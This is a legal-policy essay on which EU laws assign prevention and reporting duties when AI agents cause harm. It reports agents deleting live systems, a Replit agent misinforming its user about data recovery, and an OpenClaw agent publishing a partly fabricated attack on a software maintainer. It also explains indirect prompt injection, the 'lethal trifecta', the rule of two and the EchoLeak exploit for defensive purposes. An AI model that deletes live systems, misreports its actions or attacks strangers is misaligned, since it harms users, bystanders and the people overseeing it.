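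The Act's preventive duties, which start in December 2027, look more promising. A manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risk, which the Act defines as "the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident", with no mention of an attacker. Under the essential requirements, a product must also minimise its own negative effect on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. This wording fits an agent that takes down a live service, though legislators probably had hijacked devices in mind. The maker of an installed coding agent has no duty under the Act yet to limit destructive commands, but may have one once these provisions apply.

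### The operator's duties under NIS2

NIS2 deals with the organisation whose service fails. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, which clearly covers deleting a live environment. But the organisation has to report an incident only if it is significant, meaning that it has caused or could cause "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss for the entity concerned", or considerable damage to other people.

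For cloud providers, a Commission regulation of 2024 turns these words into numbers. An incident is significant if, among other things:

- a cloud service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes
- its availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5 percent of its EU users, or for over a million of them if that is fewer
- the provider loses more than €500,000 directly, or more than 5 percent of its annual turnover if that is less

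The thirteen-hour outage was well over both time limits, so whether AWS had to report it depends on what counts as the service. If Cost Explorer is a cloud service in its own right and nobody could use it, AWS would have to report the outage. If it is one feature of AWS, and it failed in only one of several European regions, the outage probably affected too few people to be reportable. Amazon called Cost Explorer a "single service" to show how small the disruption was, but that description would make it harder to argue that the outage was not reportable. The disagreement over whether AI or a person was at fault would not matter, because the time limits apply whatever the cause.

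After its 24-hour early warning, the organisation providing the failed service must submit a notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification. At AWS, the same company operates the service and makes the agent. If an energy utility bought Kiro and the agent deleted one of the utility's systems, the utility would have to report the incident and Amazon would not.

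Replit would probably have had nothing to report under these rules, even if it were a cloud provider in the EU large enough to be covered. Its platform kept working, and the agent destroyed only one customer's database. When data is damaged without any suspicion of malice, the incident must again affect more than 5 percent of EU users, or more than a million of them, to be reportable. A provider's agent could delete one customer's database every week without any single deletion reaching that threshold. However, the regulation requires providers to count repeated incidents with the same apparent root cause together if they cause enough combined financial loss.

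### The AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act does not list writing and installing software as a high-risk use. Even after December 2027, its most extensive duties, including reporting serious incidents, will not normally apply to a coding agent unless it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes the "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration" of personal data, as well as leaks. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities confirm that accidental deletion can be a breach, and that even a temporary loss of access can count. This definition applies even though the agent had permission to delete the data.

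The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people concerned. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. In a European version of the Replit case, Lemkin's company would be the controller of the executives' records and Replit would probably be its processor. Losing business contact details for a short time is unlikely to harm anyone, so the company might only have to record the breach internally. But it would have to decide that within 72 hours, and the agent had misinformed Lemkin about whether the data was recoverable.

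Figures on cloud spending are mostly not personal data, so the GDPR would probably require nothing after the Cost Explorer outage.

### The same deletion with different facts

In each row of this table, an agent with valid permissions deletes a live system in the EU in December 2026. The organisations and losses vary.

| What the organisation loses | Who had to prevent it | Who has to report it |
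|---|---|---|
| A large cloud provider loses a billing tool for 13 hours | The provider (NIS2) | The provider, if the outage passes the thresholds (NIS2) |
| A large energy utility loses the system that sends out repair crews | The utility (NIS2) | The utility, if the disruption is or could be severe (NIS2) |
| A software firm with 20 staff loses a catalogue of spare parts | Nobody | Nobody |
| The same firm permanently loses its customers' personal data | The firm (GDPR) | The firm, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone at risk (GDPR) |
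| The same firm restores the personal data from a backup within an hour | The firm (GDPR) | Probably nobody, but the firm must record the breach |
| A television producer loses a finished season | Nobody | Nobody |
| A small maker of installed software loses the system that delivers its security updates | Nobody until December 2027 (Cyber Resilience Act) | The maker, if the loss could increase the security risk to users (Cyber Resilience Act) |

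The amount of damage does not reliably show who has duties. The television producer may lose months of work and miss a broadcast date, but no one has to report this to an authority. The software firm that loses personal data has a duty to prevent the loss, even if it can restore everything within an hour. The company that made the agent does not have to report the deletion to an authority in any row of the table, unless it also runs the deleted system. Yet only that company is in a position to notice that its agent has deleted live systems at a utility, a software firm and a television producer in the same month.

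Even where a duty exists, it may be weak. Authorities cannot fine the small software maker in the last row for missing the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline.

### Whether this is ordinary access management

Amazon's defence suggests a broader objection, that nothing here is new and existing security law already covers it. Companies have always had to decide who can delete what, and both companies responded with controls that predate AI agents. Amazon now requires a second engineer to review access to live systems. Replit separated its development databases from the live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions normally connect to the development copy.

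Conventional software can cause larger failures. Engadget notes that a bug in Amazon's automation software caused a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services.

For an organisation covered by NIS2, the objection is largely right. The directive requires access control and backups. The 2024 regulation also requires cloud providers to give each user only the access they need, separate conflicting duties and assess the likely effect of changes before making them. If AWS had let an agent change a live system in Europe without review, it might well have broken these rules. In that case, the law would have assigned the duty to prevent the outage, and AWS would have failed to comply.

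The objection is much weaker for the television producer, which has no such duty, and it also depends on permissions doing more than they can. An agent that repairs live systems needs permission to stop, replace and sometimes delete parts of them. A company can withhold that permission, but the agent then cannot do much of the work it was bought for. Human engineers have the same permission and seldom use it to wipe a working service, because they know what would happen to the customers and to their jobs. Access systems have always relied on that judgement without having to specify it, and AWS could not pass it on to its tools when it gave them the permissions of the engineers who used them.

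Requiring a person to approve each destructive command restores some of that judgement and would probably have prevented both deletions. But this check becomes less reliable as requests increase. If most developers use an agent every week, as Amazon wanted, reviewers may have to approve so many routine changes that they stop reading them carefully.

Access management also does little to inform anyone outside the company. The public learned about the Kiro outage two months later because employees spoke to a newspaper. Under NIS2, the final report on a significant incident must give the likely root cause, but the organisation does not have to state whether an AI agent took the action, so Amazon could have written "misconfigured access controls" without mentioning Kiro.

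## A personal agent publishes an attack on a stranger

At Amazon, the same company made the agent, ran it and owned the system it deleted. In February 2026, an agent belonging to an anonymous private person published an attack on a stranger, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib. The attack harmed his reputation, which cybersecurity law does little to protect, but no service failed and no data leaked.

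### What the agent did

Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that people download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers had received so many poor AI-written contributions that they now required a person who understood the change to vouch for any new code. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement. According to Willison (2026), the agent was responding to a task labelled "good first issue", and Shambaugh rejected the code.

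The agent then went through Shambaugh's record of contributions, searched the web for personal information and wrote about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It made up some of the details. It published the text and linked to it from the public discussion of the rejected code. Later it posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh thinks the attack failed against him but would work against the right person, and he worries about how an employer's AI tools would interpret the text.

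The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run an agent on their own computers. In mid-February its operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and answer comments without asking first. The agent's personality file described it as a programming god and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down and to support free speech, but also not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

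The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative feedback, the operator told it to act more professionally. The operator left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted alone, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a person wrote it. As evidence that the agent acted alone, he cites 59 hours of continuous activity and research too quick for a person. But the operator's statement could be made up, and nobody has published logs of what happened outside GitHub, the code-sharing site the agent used. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case, *Report 6894* (2026), therefore includes the word "allegedly" in its title.

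Nobody has publicly identified the operator or said which country they live in. The legal question is therefore hypothetical: who would have had a duty if the agent had acted alone and everyone involved had been in the EU in December 2026?

### The person who ran the agent

The operator is probably not a deployer under the AI Act, because an unpaid experiment seems to count as personal use. However, contributing to widely used software is less obviously personal than booking a restaurant table. A consultant who ran the same agent to build their reputation might well be acting professionally.

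Whether the operator counts as a deployer makes little practical difference, because deployers of agents that are not high-risk have very few duties. The most relevant one is to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A quarrel over a code change may not be such a matter, and the account already identified itself as an OpenClaw agent. The operator could even be a provider, and the personal-use exclusion only applies to deployers. Someone who combines OpenClaw with a rented model, names the result and puts it to use has arguably developed an AI system. Even then, the main consequence would be more transparency duties.

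The GDPR applies more clearly, despite its exemption for household activity. In 2003 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who put information about her colleagues on a website. Anyone on the internet could read it, so it was no longer a private matter. The operator would lose the exemption for the same reason. The operator would also probably be the controller, because they gave the agent a blog and told it to post without asking.

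As controller, the operator would have to keep the published data accurate, and Shambaugh could demand correction or erasure. The operator might be able to defend the publication as journalism, because countries must make exceptions for journalism where free expression requires them. In 2019 the Court accepted that a private person's YouTube video could count as journalism. Invented facts would make that defence harder.

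The GDPR therefore obliges someone to prevent this behaviour, but nobody knew who. OpenClaw requires no registration, and Shambaugh considers it impossible in practice to find out whose computer an agent is running on. A court might order a hosting company or model provider to hand over account records, but only after the damage is done. Criminal defamation law, where it exists, is also hard to apply because it usually requires intent, and the operator may never have read the text.

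### The software's author and the model providers

The AI Act's open-source exemption does not remove its transparency duties, which probably apply to OpenClaw because its agents converse with people and generate text. But a volunteer who gives software away may not have these duties, because placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a hobby project may not be one. The GDPR does not bind the software's author, because the software processes data on the operator's machine and the author never handles it.

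The model providers are easier to find, but the operator switched between models from several companies, and none of them could see everything the agent did. The AI Act requires model providers to document their models, with some exemptions for open-source ones. Providers of the most capable models must also address systemic risks, but damage to one person's reputation is unlikely to qualify. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, cite the attack as evidence that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. They want the Commission's AI Office to explain what model providers must do about "foreseeable" uses of their models in agents. A clearer rule might have led one of these companies to test how its model responds to rejection, but it would not have shown that company what the agent was doing with the other models.

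### The site that hosted the text

Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent posted the text on GitHub. Under the Digital Services Act, GitHub is a host, a company that stores information for its users. Hosts are not liable for illegal content they do not know about, and no authority may impose a general duty on them to monitor what users post.

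A host's duties begin with a complaint. It must provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content, consider each report carefully and promptly, and tell the sender what it decided. If the report makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about the content and must act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability.

The attack's legality would depend mainly on national defamation law. Calling someone insecure is probably an opinion, while inventing facts about their conduct may be defamatory, and a host would often struggle to tell the two apart. Larger platforms must also suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content, but this duty would not cover a single attack. Victims do not always want removal, and Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record.

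Hosts may in future have to check more content before it is published. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the operator of a Romanian classified-advertising site was responsible under the GDPR for sensitive personal data in a false advertisement for sexual services, and should have checked the advertisement before publication. An article about someone's coding record does not contain sensitive data of that kind, so GitHub could argue that the ruling does not apply.

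### Whether anyone must make such an agent safe

None of these duties requires the maker of an agent to prevent it from harming strangers. Nannini and colleagues argue that this gap is structural, because an agent that is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product falls between the AI Act, the General Product Safety Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act.

They are largely right about the AI Act, since writing software is not a high-risk use. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation probably does not cover an openly hostile article that did not change Shambaugh's mind, because the ban applies only to techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm. However, the Act's preamble describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for AI systems "related to products" that are not high-risk.

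That regulation has required consumer products to be safe since December 2024. Nannini and colleagues doubt that it covers pure software, because legislators included software in the Product Liability Directive's definition of a product at around the same time but left it out of this regulation's. The Commission takes the view that it does, which it set out in a Q&A in November 2024. Until then, most lawyers had thought software mattered only as part of a physical product, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*. Cooley's *European Commission* (2024) called the new position controversial.

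The Commission has since repeated it in guidelines. Taylor Wessing's *New guidance on the General Product Safety Regulation* (2025) reports that apps, software and chatbots count as products under these guidelines. Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Product Safety Regulation* adds that they list low-risk AI products outside the AI Act as an example of what the regulation covers. In a later note, Taylor Wessing (2025) described the inclusion of pure software as questionable, given how the law came about. The regulation's definition of a product, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Product* entry, covers "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. "Item" could include software, but the wording does not settle whether it does, and guidelines do not bind the courts.

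If the Commission is right, the gap is much smaller than Nannini and colleagues suggest. A company that sold a companionship agent to consumers would have to assess its dangers in advance and report accidents that seriously harmed someone's health. The regulation would still not protect Shambaugh, because it covers only commercial supply and deals with health and safety. He had not used the agent, and the main damage was to his reputation.

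Nannini and colleagues say the Cyber Resilience Act deals with security and cannot require an agent to avoid hurting people when it is operating normally. People are still relevant to the Act, because the EU's definition of cybersecurity includes protecting "other persons affected by cyber threats". But the threat must involve harm to networks or information systems, and a website that publishes an insulting article is working normally. OpenClaw might also be outside the Act as non-commercial software. An organisation that gave sustained support to such software for commercial use would have some lighter duties, but these are also about security.

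Their conclusion therefore holds for a stranger's reputation, at least with respect to makers. The GDPR does impose duties before publication, but they fall on the operator.

There are reasonable arguments against imposing a safety duty on developers of open-source agents. It could drive volunteers away from open-source projects without making users more careful, and makers of word processors don't have to prevent libel. But that comparison is weaker for software that can find a target, write about him and publish the result before anyone has read it.

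### What product liability would pay for

Makers of such agents may have to pay for the damage even if they have no safety duty. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defects, even if they were not at fault. According to the European Parliament, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble, which Lexaris reproduces, treats software, including cloud software, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. The directive therefore covers a browser-based agent that falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

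The directive compensates only some kinds of loss:

| Hypothetical loss caused by a defective commercial agent | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A published attack causes a medically recognised mental illness | Yes |
| A published attack costs the victim a job, without injury | No |
| The agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| The agent deletes a company's customer database | No |
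| The agent overheats a boiler and burns down a home | Yes |
| The agent makes a bad investment | No |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Nannini and colleagues seem to have missed this limit, because their example of product liability is a financial agent that uses outdated data and leads a client to sell at a loss. That client has lost only money, and might have a claim under contract law instead.

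Even with a medical diagnosis, Shambaugh would have trouble finding a manufacturer to sue. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. However, IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. The operator used the software but did not sell it. A company that rented out one of the models might count as a manufacturer, but Shambaugh would have to show that its model was defective and caused the harm.

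Under the directive, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Victims cannot rely on this presumption where no such rule exists, so the missing safety duty also weakens claims for compensation. Victims can still ask for evidence to be disclosed, and courts can relax the burden of proof in technically complex cases.

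### The dispute over new liability rules

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to claim compensation from someone at fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026 that national governments had been reluctant and no agreement was in sight.

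The proposal would have allowed courts to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour, but only if the victim first showed that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage. For private users, the presumption would have applied only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set conditions that they were required and able to set. The presumption might have helped against an operator who had rewritten the agent's personality, but it would have been little help against one who had kept the default settings.

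Socialist and Green members now want liability rules back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new act to cover the testing and development of AI as well. The new Product Liability Directive already treats software much like chargers, so her comparison partly misses the harder cases, which involve damage that the directive leaves out or people who are not manufacturers. Soares reports that Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, argues that fines under the Act do not compensate victims, who still have to prove fault and causation when a system acts autonomously.

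Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and is falling behind American and Chinese developers. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has also repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The worry about competitiveness deserves some weight, especially for small developers who could not afford insurance or a long lawsuit. The claim that the Act is sufficient is less convincing for personal agents, because its strictest duties do not cover them. The centre-right is also divided, as Axel Voss, a German conservative, has proposed an international inspection regime that would include liability requirements.

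CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, examines financial losses that product liability does not cover. If an agent buys the wrong thing, existing rules give little guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller should share the loss. Busch suggests using the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, to clarify whether purchases by agents are valid contracts. That would help the owner of a shopping agent, but a person attacked by somebody else's agent has no contract with anyone involved.

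In the United States, the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports experts' warnings that existing law may not cover rogue agents. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such a law might help third parties like Shambaugh, but he would still need to find out which of the operator's several models had written the attack.

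## An email assistant that reads, remembers and acts

Nobody has publicly identified the person who ran the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but the responsible party is easier to find when a business runs the agent. Suppose a 30-person firm in Valencia manages rented flats and subscribes to an AI assistant for its shared mailbox. The assistant reads messages from tenants, landlords and tradespeople, remembers earlier correspondence, searches the firm's files and sends replies. Managing flats is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, and NIS2 does not list it as a sector, so most of the firm's duties come from privacy law.

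Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published the most detailed official guidance on such agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, on 18 February 2026. Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, calls the AEPD the first European data protection authority to issue such elaborate guidance on agents. The UK regulator had published a concise commentary a month earlier. The Spanish guidance is for organisations whose agents handle personal data, and it does not cover household use or the training of language models.

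### Who is responsible when the agent chooses the steps

The controller is whoever decides how to use personal data. The AEPD says a firm that chooses to use an agent has made a decision about means, and is therefore the controller for every step the agent takes, including steps the firm did not foresee. This applies even though an agent seems to make it harder to say who decides, since nobody at the firm decided that the assistant should open a tenant's payment history before answering her question about a broken lift.

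The authority suggests imagining that people did the same work, to cut through what it calls "technological fog". Its example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels and buys the tickets. The legal analysis starts where it would for an office assistant or an outside travel agency. If a receptionist in Valencia would need a reason to open the payment history, the email assistant needs one too.

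The company that rents out the assistant is normally a processor, because it handles the mail on the firm's behalf. The company that supplies the language model is also a processor if it receives personal data. A weather site that receives no personal data has no role under the GDPR. An insurer that receives a tenant's claim is a controller in its own right. The assistant might contact all of them in one afternoon, so the AEPD expects the firm to document in advance where data goes and what role each recipient has. It recommends restricting the assistant to a list of approved services.

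A processor that uses the mail for its own purposes, such as training its next model, becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The firm must also stop the assistant from accepting other companies' terms or consenting on an employee's behalf without a check.

The firm cannot pass its responsibility to the employee who supervises the assistant. The AEPD says firms may be tempted to do this after something goes wrong, but that the supervisor's role cannot replace the controller's own care in choosing and designing the system. If Kiro had deleted personal data, Amazon's explanation of "user error" would probably not have satisfied the AEPD.

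All this assigns responsibility clearly, but a firm with 30 staff may struggle to meet it. The authority admits that contracts for online services often do not fit local law and that suppliers change them unilaterally. It tells controllers to keep reviewing the terms and suggests that an agent could help them do so. These reviews can alert a small customer to a bad change, but its only remedy may be to stop using the service.

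### What the assistant may remember

A language model on its own retains no information between tasks, so designers add memory. The AEPD separates working memory, which the agent uses to do its job, from logs, which record what it did. Working memory can hold facts about people, examples of past cases and rules the agent has refined for itself. It can also change the agent's behaviour over time, which is more of a problem for product law.

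Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Suppose a tenant writes to a property firm in March that she is behind with the rent because she is having chemotherapy. The firm may use this to agree a payment plan. In September she applies for a larger flat, and the firm's email assistant finds the message in its memory and describes her to the landlord as a risk. The firm has now used information about her illness for a purpose she did not share it for, even though everything the assistant said is true and no data has left the firm's systems improperly.

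The AEPD describes two extremes of memory design. In one, everything goes into a single store and the agent picks out what seems useful. In the other, the designers divide the memory by type of work, then by case and by user. Dividing the memory would have kept the chemotherapy message away from the September application, but it also makes the assistant less useful, because past cases help it answer new ones. The AEPD asks controllers to consider whether the agent needs past customers' personal data for that. Often it does not, because the assistant can remember that a certain lift breaks down in hot weather without remembering who complained.

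Erasure is harder because the assistant may have summarised the tenant's emails, built a profile of her and sent parts of the emails to a model provider that keeps logs. If she moves out and asks the firm to delete her data, the firm may keep some records, such as those that tax law requires, but it must find and delete the rest, so deleting the emails alone is not enough. The AEPD says designers must plan for access, correction and erasure from the start. It recommends fixed retention periods, automatic removal of old entries and an option to switch off lasting memory, which it distinguishes from telling the agent to ignore what it has stored.

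The firm needs logs to find out what the assistant did, but they create another copy of everyone's correspondence. The authority would let the model provider record only the origin and type of each request, and would keep the full record under the controller's own rules.

### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if the decision is necessary for a contract, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

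Article 22 probably applies if the assistant turns down an applicant for a flat and no person reviews the application. It does not apply when the assistant sorts messages by subject. For cases in between, the AEPD follows older European guidelines and considers whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

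Having an employee approve the outcome does not necessarily avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A shortlist of applicants that an employee approves without reading would probably be treated the same way. According to the AEPD, real supervision requires authority to change the outcome, training, independence, the relevant information and enough time for each decision. An inspector could check several of these, and would find no real supervision if one employee had confirmed 200 rejections in an hour.

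Most of the assistant's actions are too minor for Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of sending an email, which makes no decision about anyone but can disclose confidential information to the wrong person. The firm must deal with this under its general duty to manage risk. The authority suggests human approval for irreversible actions, including sending communications. Requiring approval for every reply would remove much of the reason for having the assistant, so the firm has to decide which messages need it.

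### Reading other people's messages

The ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which EU countries apply through their own laws, protects the confidentiality of communications over public networks. Nobody except the users may listen to, store or intercept a message without their consent, unless a law authorises it. The rule protects companies as well as people and covers all content, whether or not it is personal data, so it would cover a price negotiation between two building contractors that named no individual. Since December 2020 it has also covered web-based email and messaging apps.

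The Valencia firm is a party to the messages people send it, so it can probably let its assistant read them, much as it can let a secretary open the post. An email provider that switches on an assistant in all its customers' mailboxes is in a weaker position because it is not a party to the messages. Even if the recipient agrees, the sender is also a user and may not have agreed. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule still protects a message after it arrives or whether only the GDPR then applies.

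A separate rule in the directive requires consent before anyone stores or reads information on a person's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. This rule matters when the assistant is installed on an employee's phone. The Commission proposed a replacement for the directive in 2017 but withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Spanish guidance is almost entirely about the GDPR, so a firm that followed it closely could still overlook the directive's rules.

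### Prompt injection and the rule of 2

An email assistant is exposed to prompt injection because it reads text from strangers. A language model receives its owner's instructions together with the text it is working on, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. An outsider can therefore send an email containing instructions for the assistant, and the assistant may follow them. The AEPD calls this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct prompt injection, in which someone types the instructions into the agent.

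The software developer Simon Willison described the most dangerous combination of capabilities in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025). He wrote that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. He distrusted products that promised to catch 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

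That October, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule, drawing also on a rule for the code of Google's Chromium browser. Until someone finds a reliable defence, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have human approval or another reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the inclusion of changing things, because his own version covered only data theft and not other harms, such as an agent deleting files on a stranger's instructions.

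Less than four months later the rule appeared in the Spanish guidance. The AEPD applies it to an agent that answers email automatically, and concludes that nobody should allow one with all three properties. The Valencia firm could remove any one of them:

| What the assistant goes without | Possible arrangement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It answers only verified contacts | Someone takes over a tenant's email account |
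| Sensitive data | It answers general enquiries and cannot open files or old messages | It sends strangers false or abusive replies |
| Freedom to act | It drafts replies and an employee sends them | The employee approves drafts without reading them |

The first arrangement shuts out new applicants. The second hardly works for a mailbox, because incoming messages contain personal data. Human approval is therefore the firm's remaining way to follow the rule of 2, and its value depends on how carefully the employee reads.

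Willison, posting as simonw on Hacker News, soon pointed out that Meta's diagram marked as safe the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things, even though an agent with both can do harm without access to private data. Meta says the rule does not deal with agents' mistakes or excessive permissions. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security, and adds that data protection also requires accurate, up-to-date and unbiased information.

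The rule is not law, but the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art. After February 2026, a Spanish firm that let an unsupervised assistant combine all three properties would find it hard to argue that its security was appropriate.

The Dutch authority issued a blunter warning on 12 February against OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Shambaugh, and similar open-source agents. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* reports its concern that users give such agents full access to their computers, including email, files and online services. The authority urged people and companies to keep these agents off sensitive systems, according to MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026). Hennis's *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (2026) reports later Spanish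 advice to give agents "keys, not blank cheques". Suppliers have begun to give similar advice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns business customers that a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent may take, which was the weakness behind the Kiro deletion.

### EchoLeak

A flaw called EchoLeak showed that the danger was real in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. An outsider could have obtained private data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*). The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3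 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously.

There was no known attack, so there was no breach to report. The GDPR's security duty still applied to Microsoft as processor and to its customers as controllers, although only Microsoft could repair the flaw.

If criminals exploited a similar flaw in December 2026, Microsoft would have to tell its customers under the GDPR. It would also have to warn the cybersecurity authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act if the assistant counted as a product or part of one. The customers might then have to notify their data protection authorities, and a hospital or energy company might also have to report under NIS2. Somebody would be responsible for prevention, detection and reporting. The laws work well here because they were written for cases with an attacker, a flaw, personal data and a known supplier.

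### Harm without any misuse of data

The assistant can also hurt people when no one attacks it or misuses their data. The AEPD recognises this problem in principle and has a category for threats that arise from processing the GDPR permits.

Suppose a tenant asks the firm during a power cut when the electricity will be back. The assistant finds her building, uses her name correctly and tells her it will take an hour, a figure it has made up. She leaves her insulin in the fridge, the power stays off until the next day and the insulin spoils. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but the time the power returns is not information about her. There is also no breach to report, because no data leaked.

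The GDPR arguably still applies, but protection against bad advice should not depend on whether the person gave her name. Controllers must manage risks to people's rights and freedoms, the law's preamble mentions physical damage, and the AEPD tells controllers to consider side effects. On that view, the firm should have foreseen that its assistant might invent answers. However, the harm came from a false statement about the electricity supply and had nothing to do with her name and address. If she had asked the same question anonymously through a chat window, and the firm had kept nothing that could identify her, the GDPR would not have applied.

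The assistant may also make sensitive inferences that the firm never planned. Another tenant asks for a ground-floor flat, wants to park near the door and keeps moving appointments. The assistant infers that he is seriously ill and starts answering him last, because earlier cases like his took a long time. Health data has special legal protection, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. The firm is probably breaking the law without knowing it. If the assistant wrote "ill" in its memory, the tenant could find the word by asking for his data, but if the inference only affected the order of the replies, there may be nothing to find. The AEPD suggests filters between the agent's steps to detect sensitive data, but a filter that recognises medical terms would not detect a low priority score.

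Some of the people mentioned in the firm's emails have never dealt with it. For example, a tenant complains that the owner-occupier upstairs drinks and shouts at night. The firm is now the controller of this information about the neighbour, whether or not it is true. In general, it must tell him within a month that it has the data and where it came from, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Few firms would have written to him when such complaints were kept in a filing cabinet, where they probably did him little harm. An assistant with a lasting memory can bring the complaint up two years later, when he asks the firm to let his flat.

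The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, has dealt with a similar problem on a larger scale. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted in July for public consultation, accept that a company collecting web pages to train AI may not have to inform everyone individually. The guidelines cover training rather than agents, but a firm with thousands of strangers in its mailbox might use the same argument. It would be less convincing for a neighbour whose address the firm already has. He also has rights of access and erasure, but he is unlikely to use them if he doesn't know the firm holds anything about him.

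### The company that designs the assistant

Many of the remedies in the Spanish guidance are design features, such as divided memory, entries that people can delete, and approval before sending. The GDPR's duty to build in data protection falls on controllers, and its preamble only encourages producers to help. If the Valencia firm installed the assistant on its own servers and the maker never handled the mail, the maker would be neither controller nor processor. The firm could not build divided memory itself, so it could only ask the maker for it or buy from someone else.

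A maker that hosts the assistant is normally a processor, so authorities can deal with it directly. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised joint guidelines with the Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law interact, which could clarify what such companies owe their customers. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, published its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026). It had spent recent weeks discussing these products with several of those companies. A regulator in that position has leverage that no single customer has, and can ask how a company designs its assistants' memory before millions of people connect their mailboxes.

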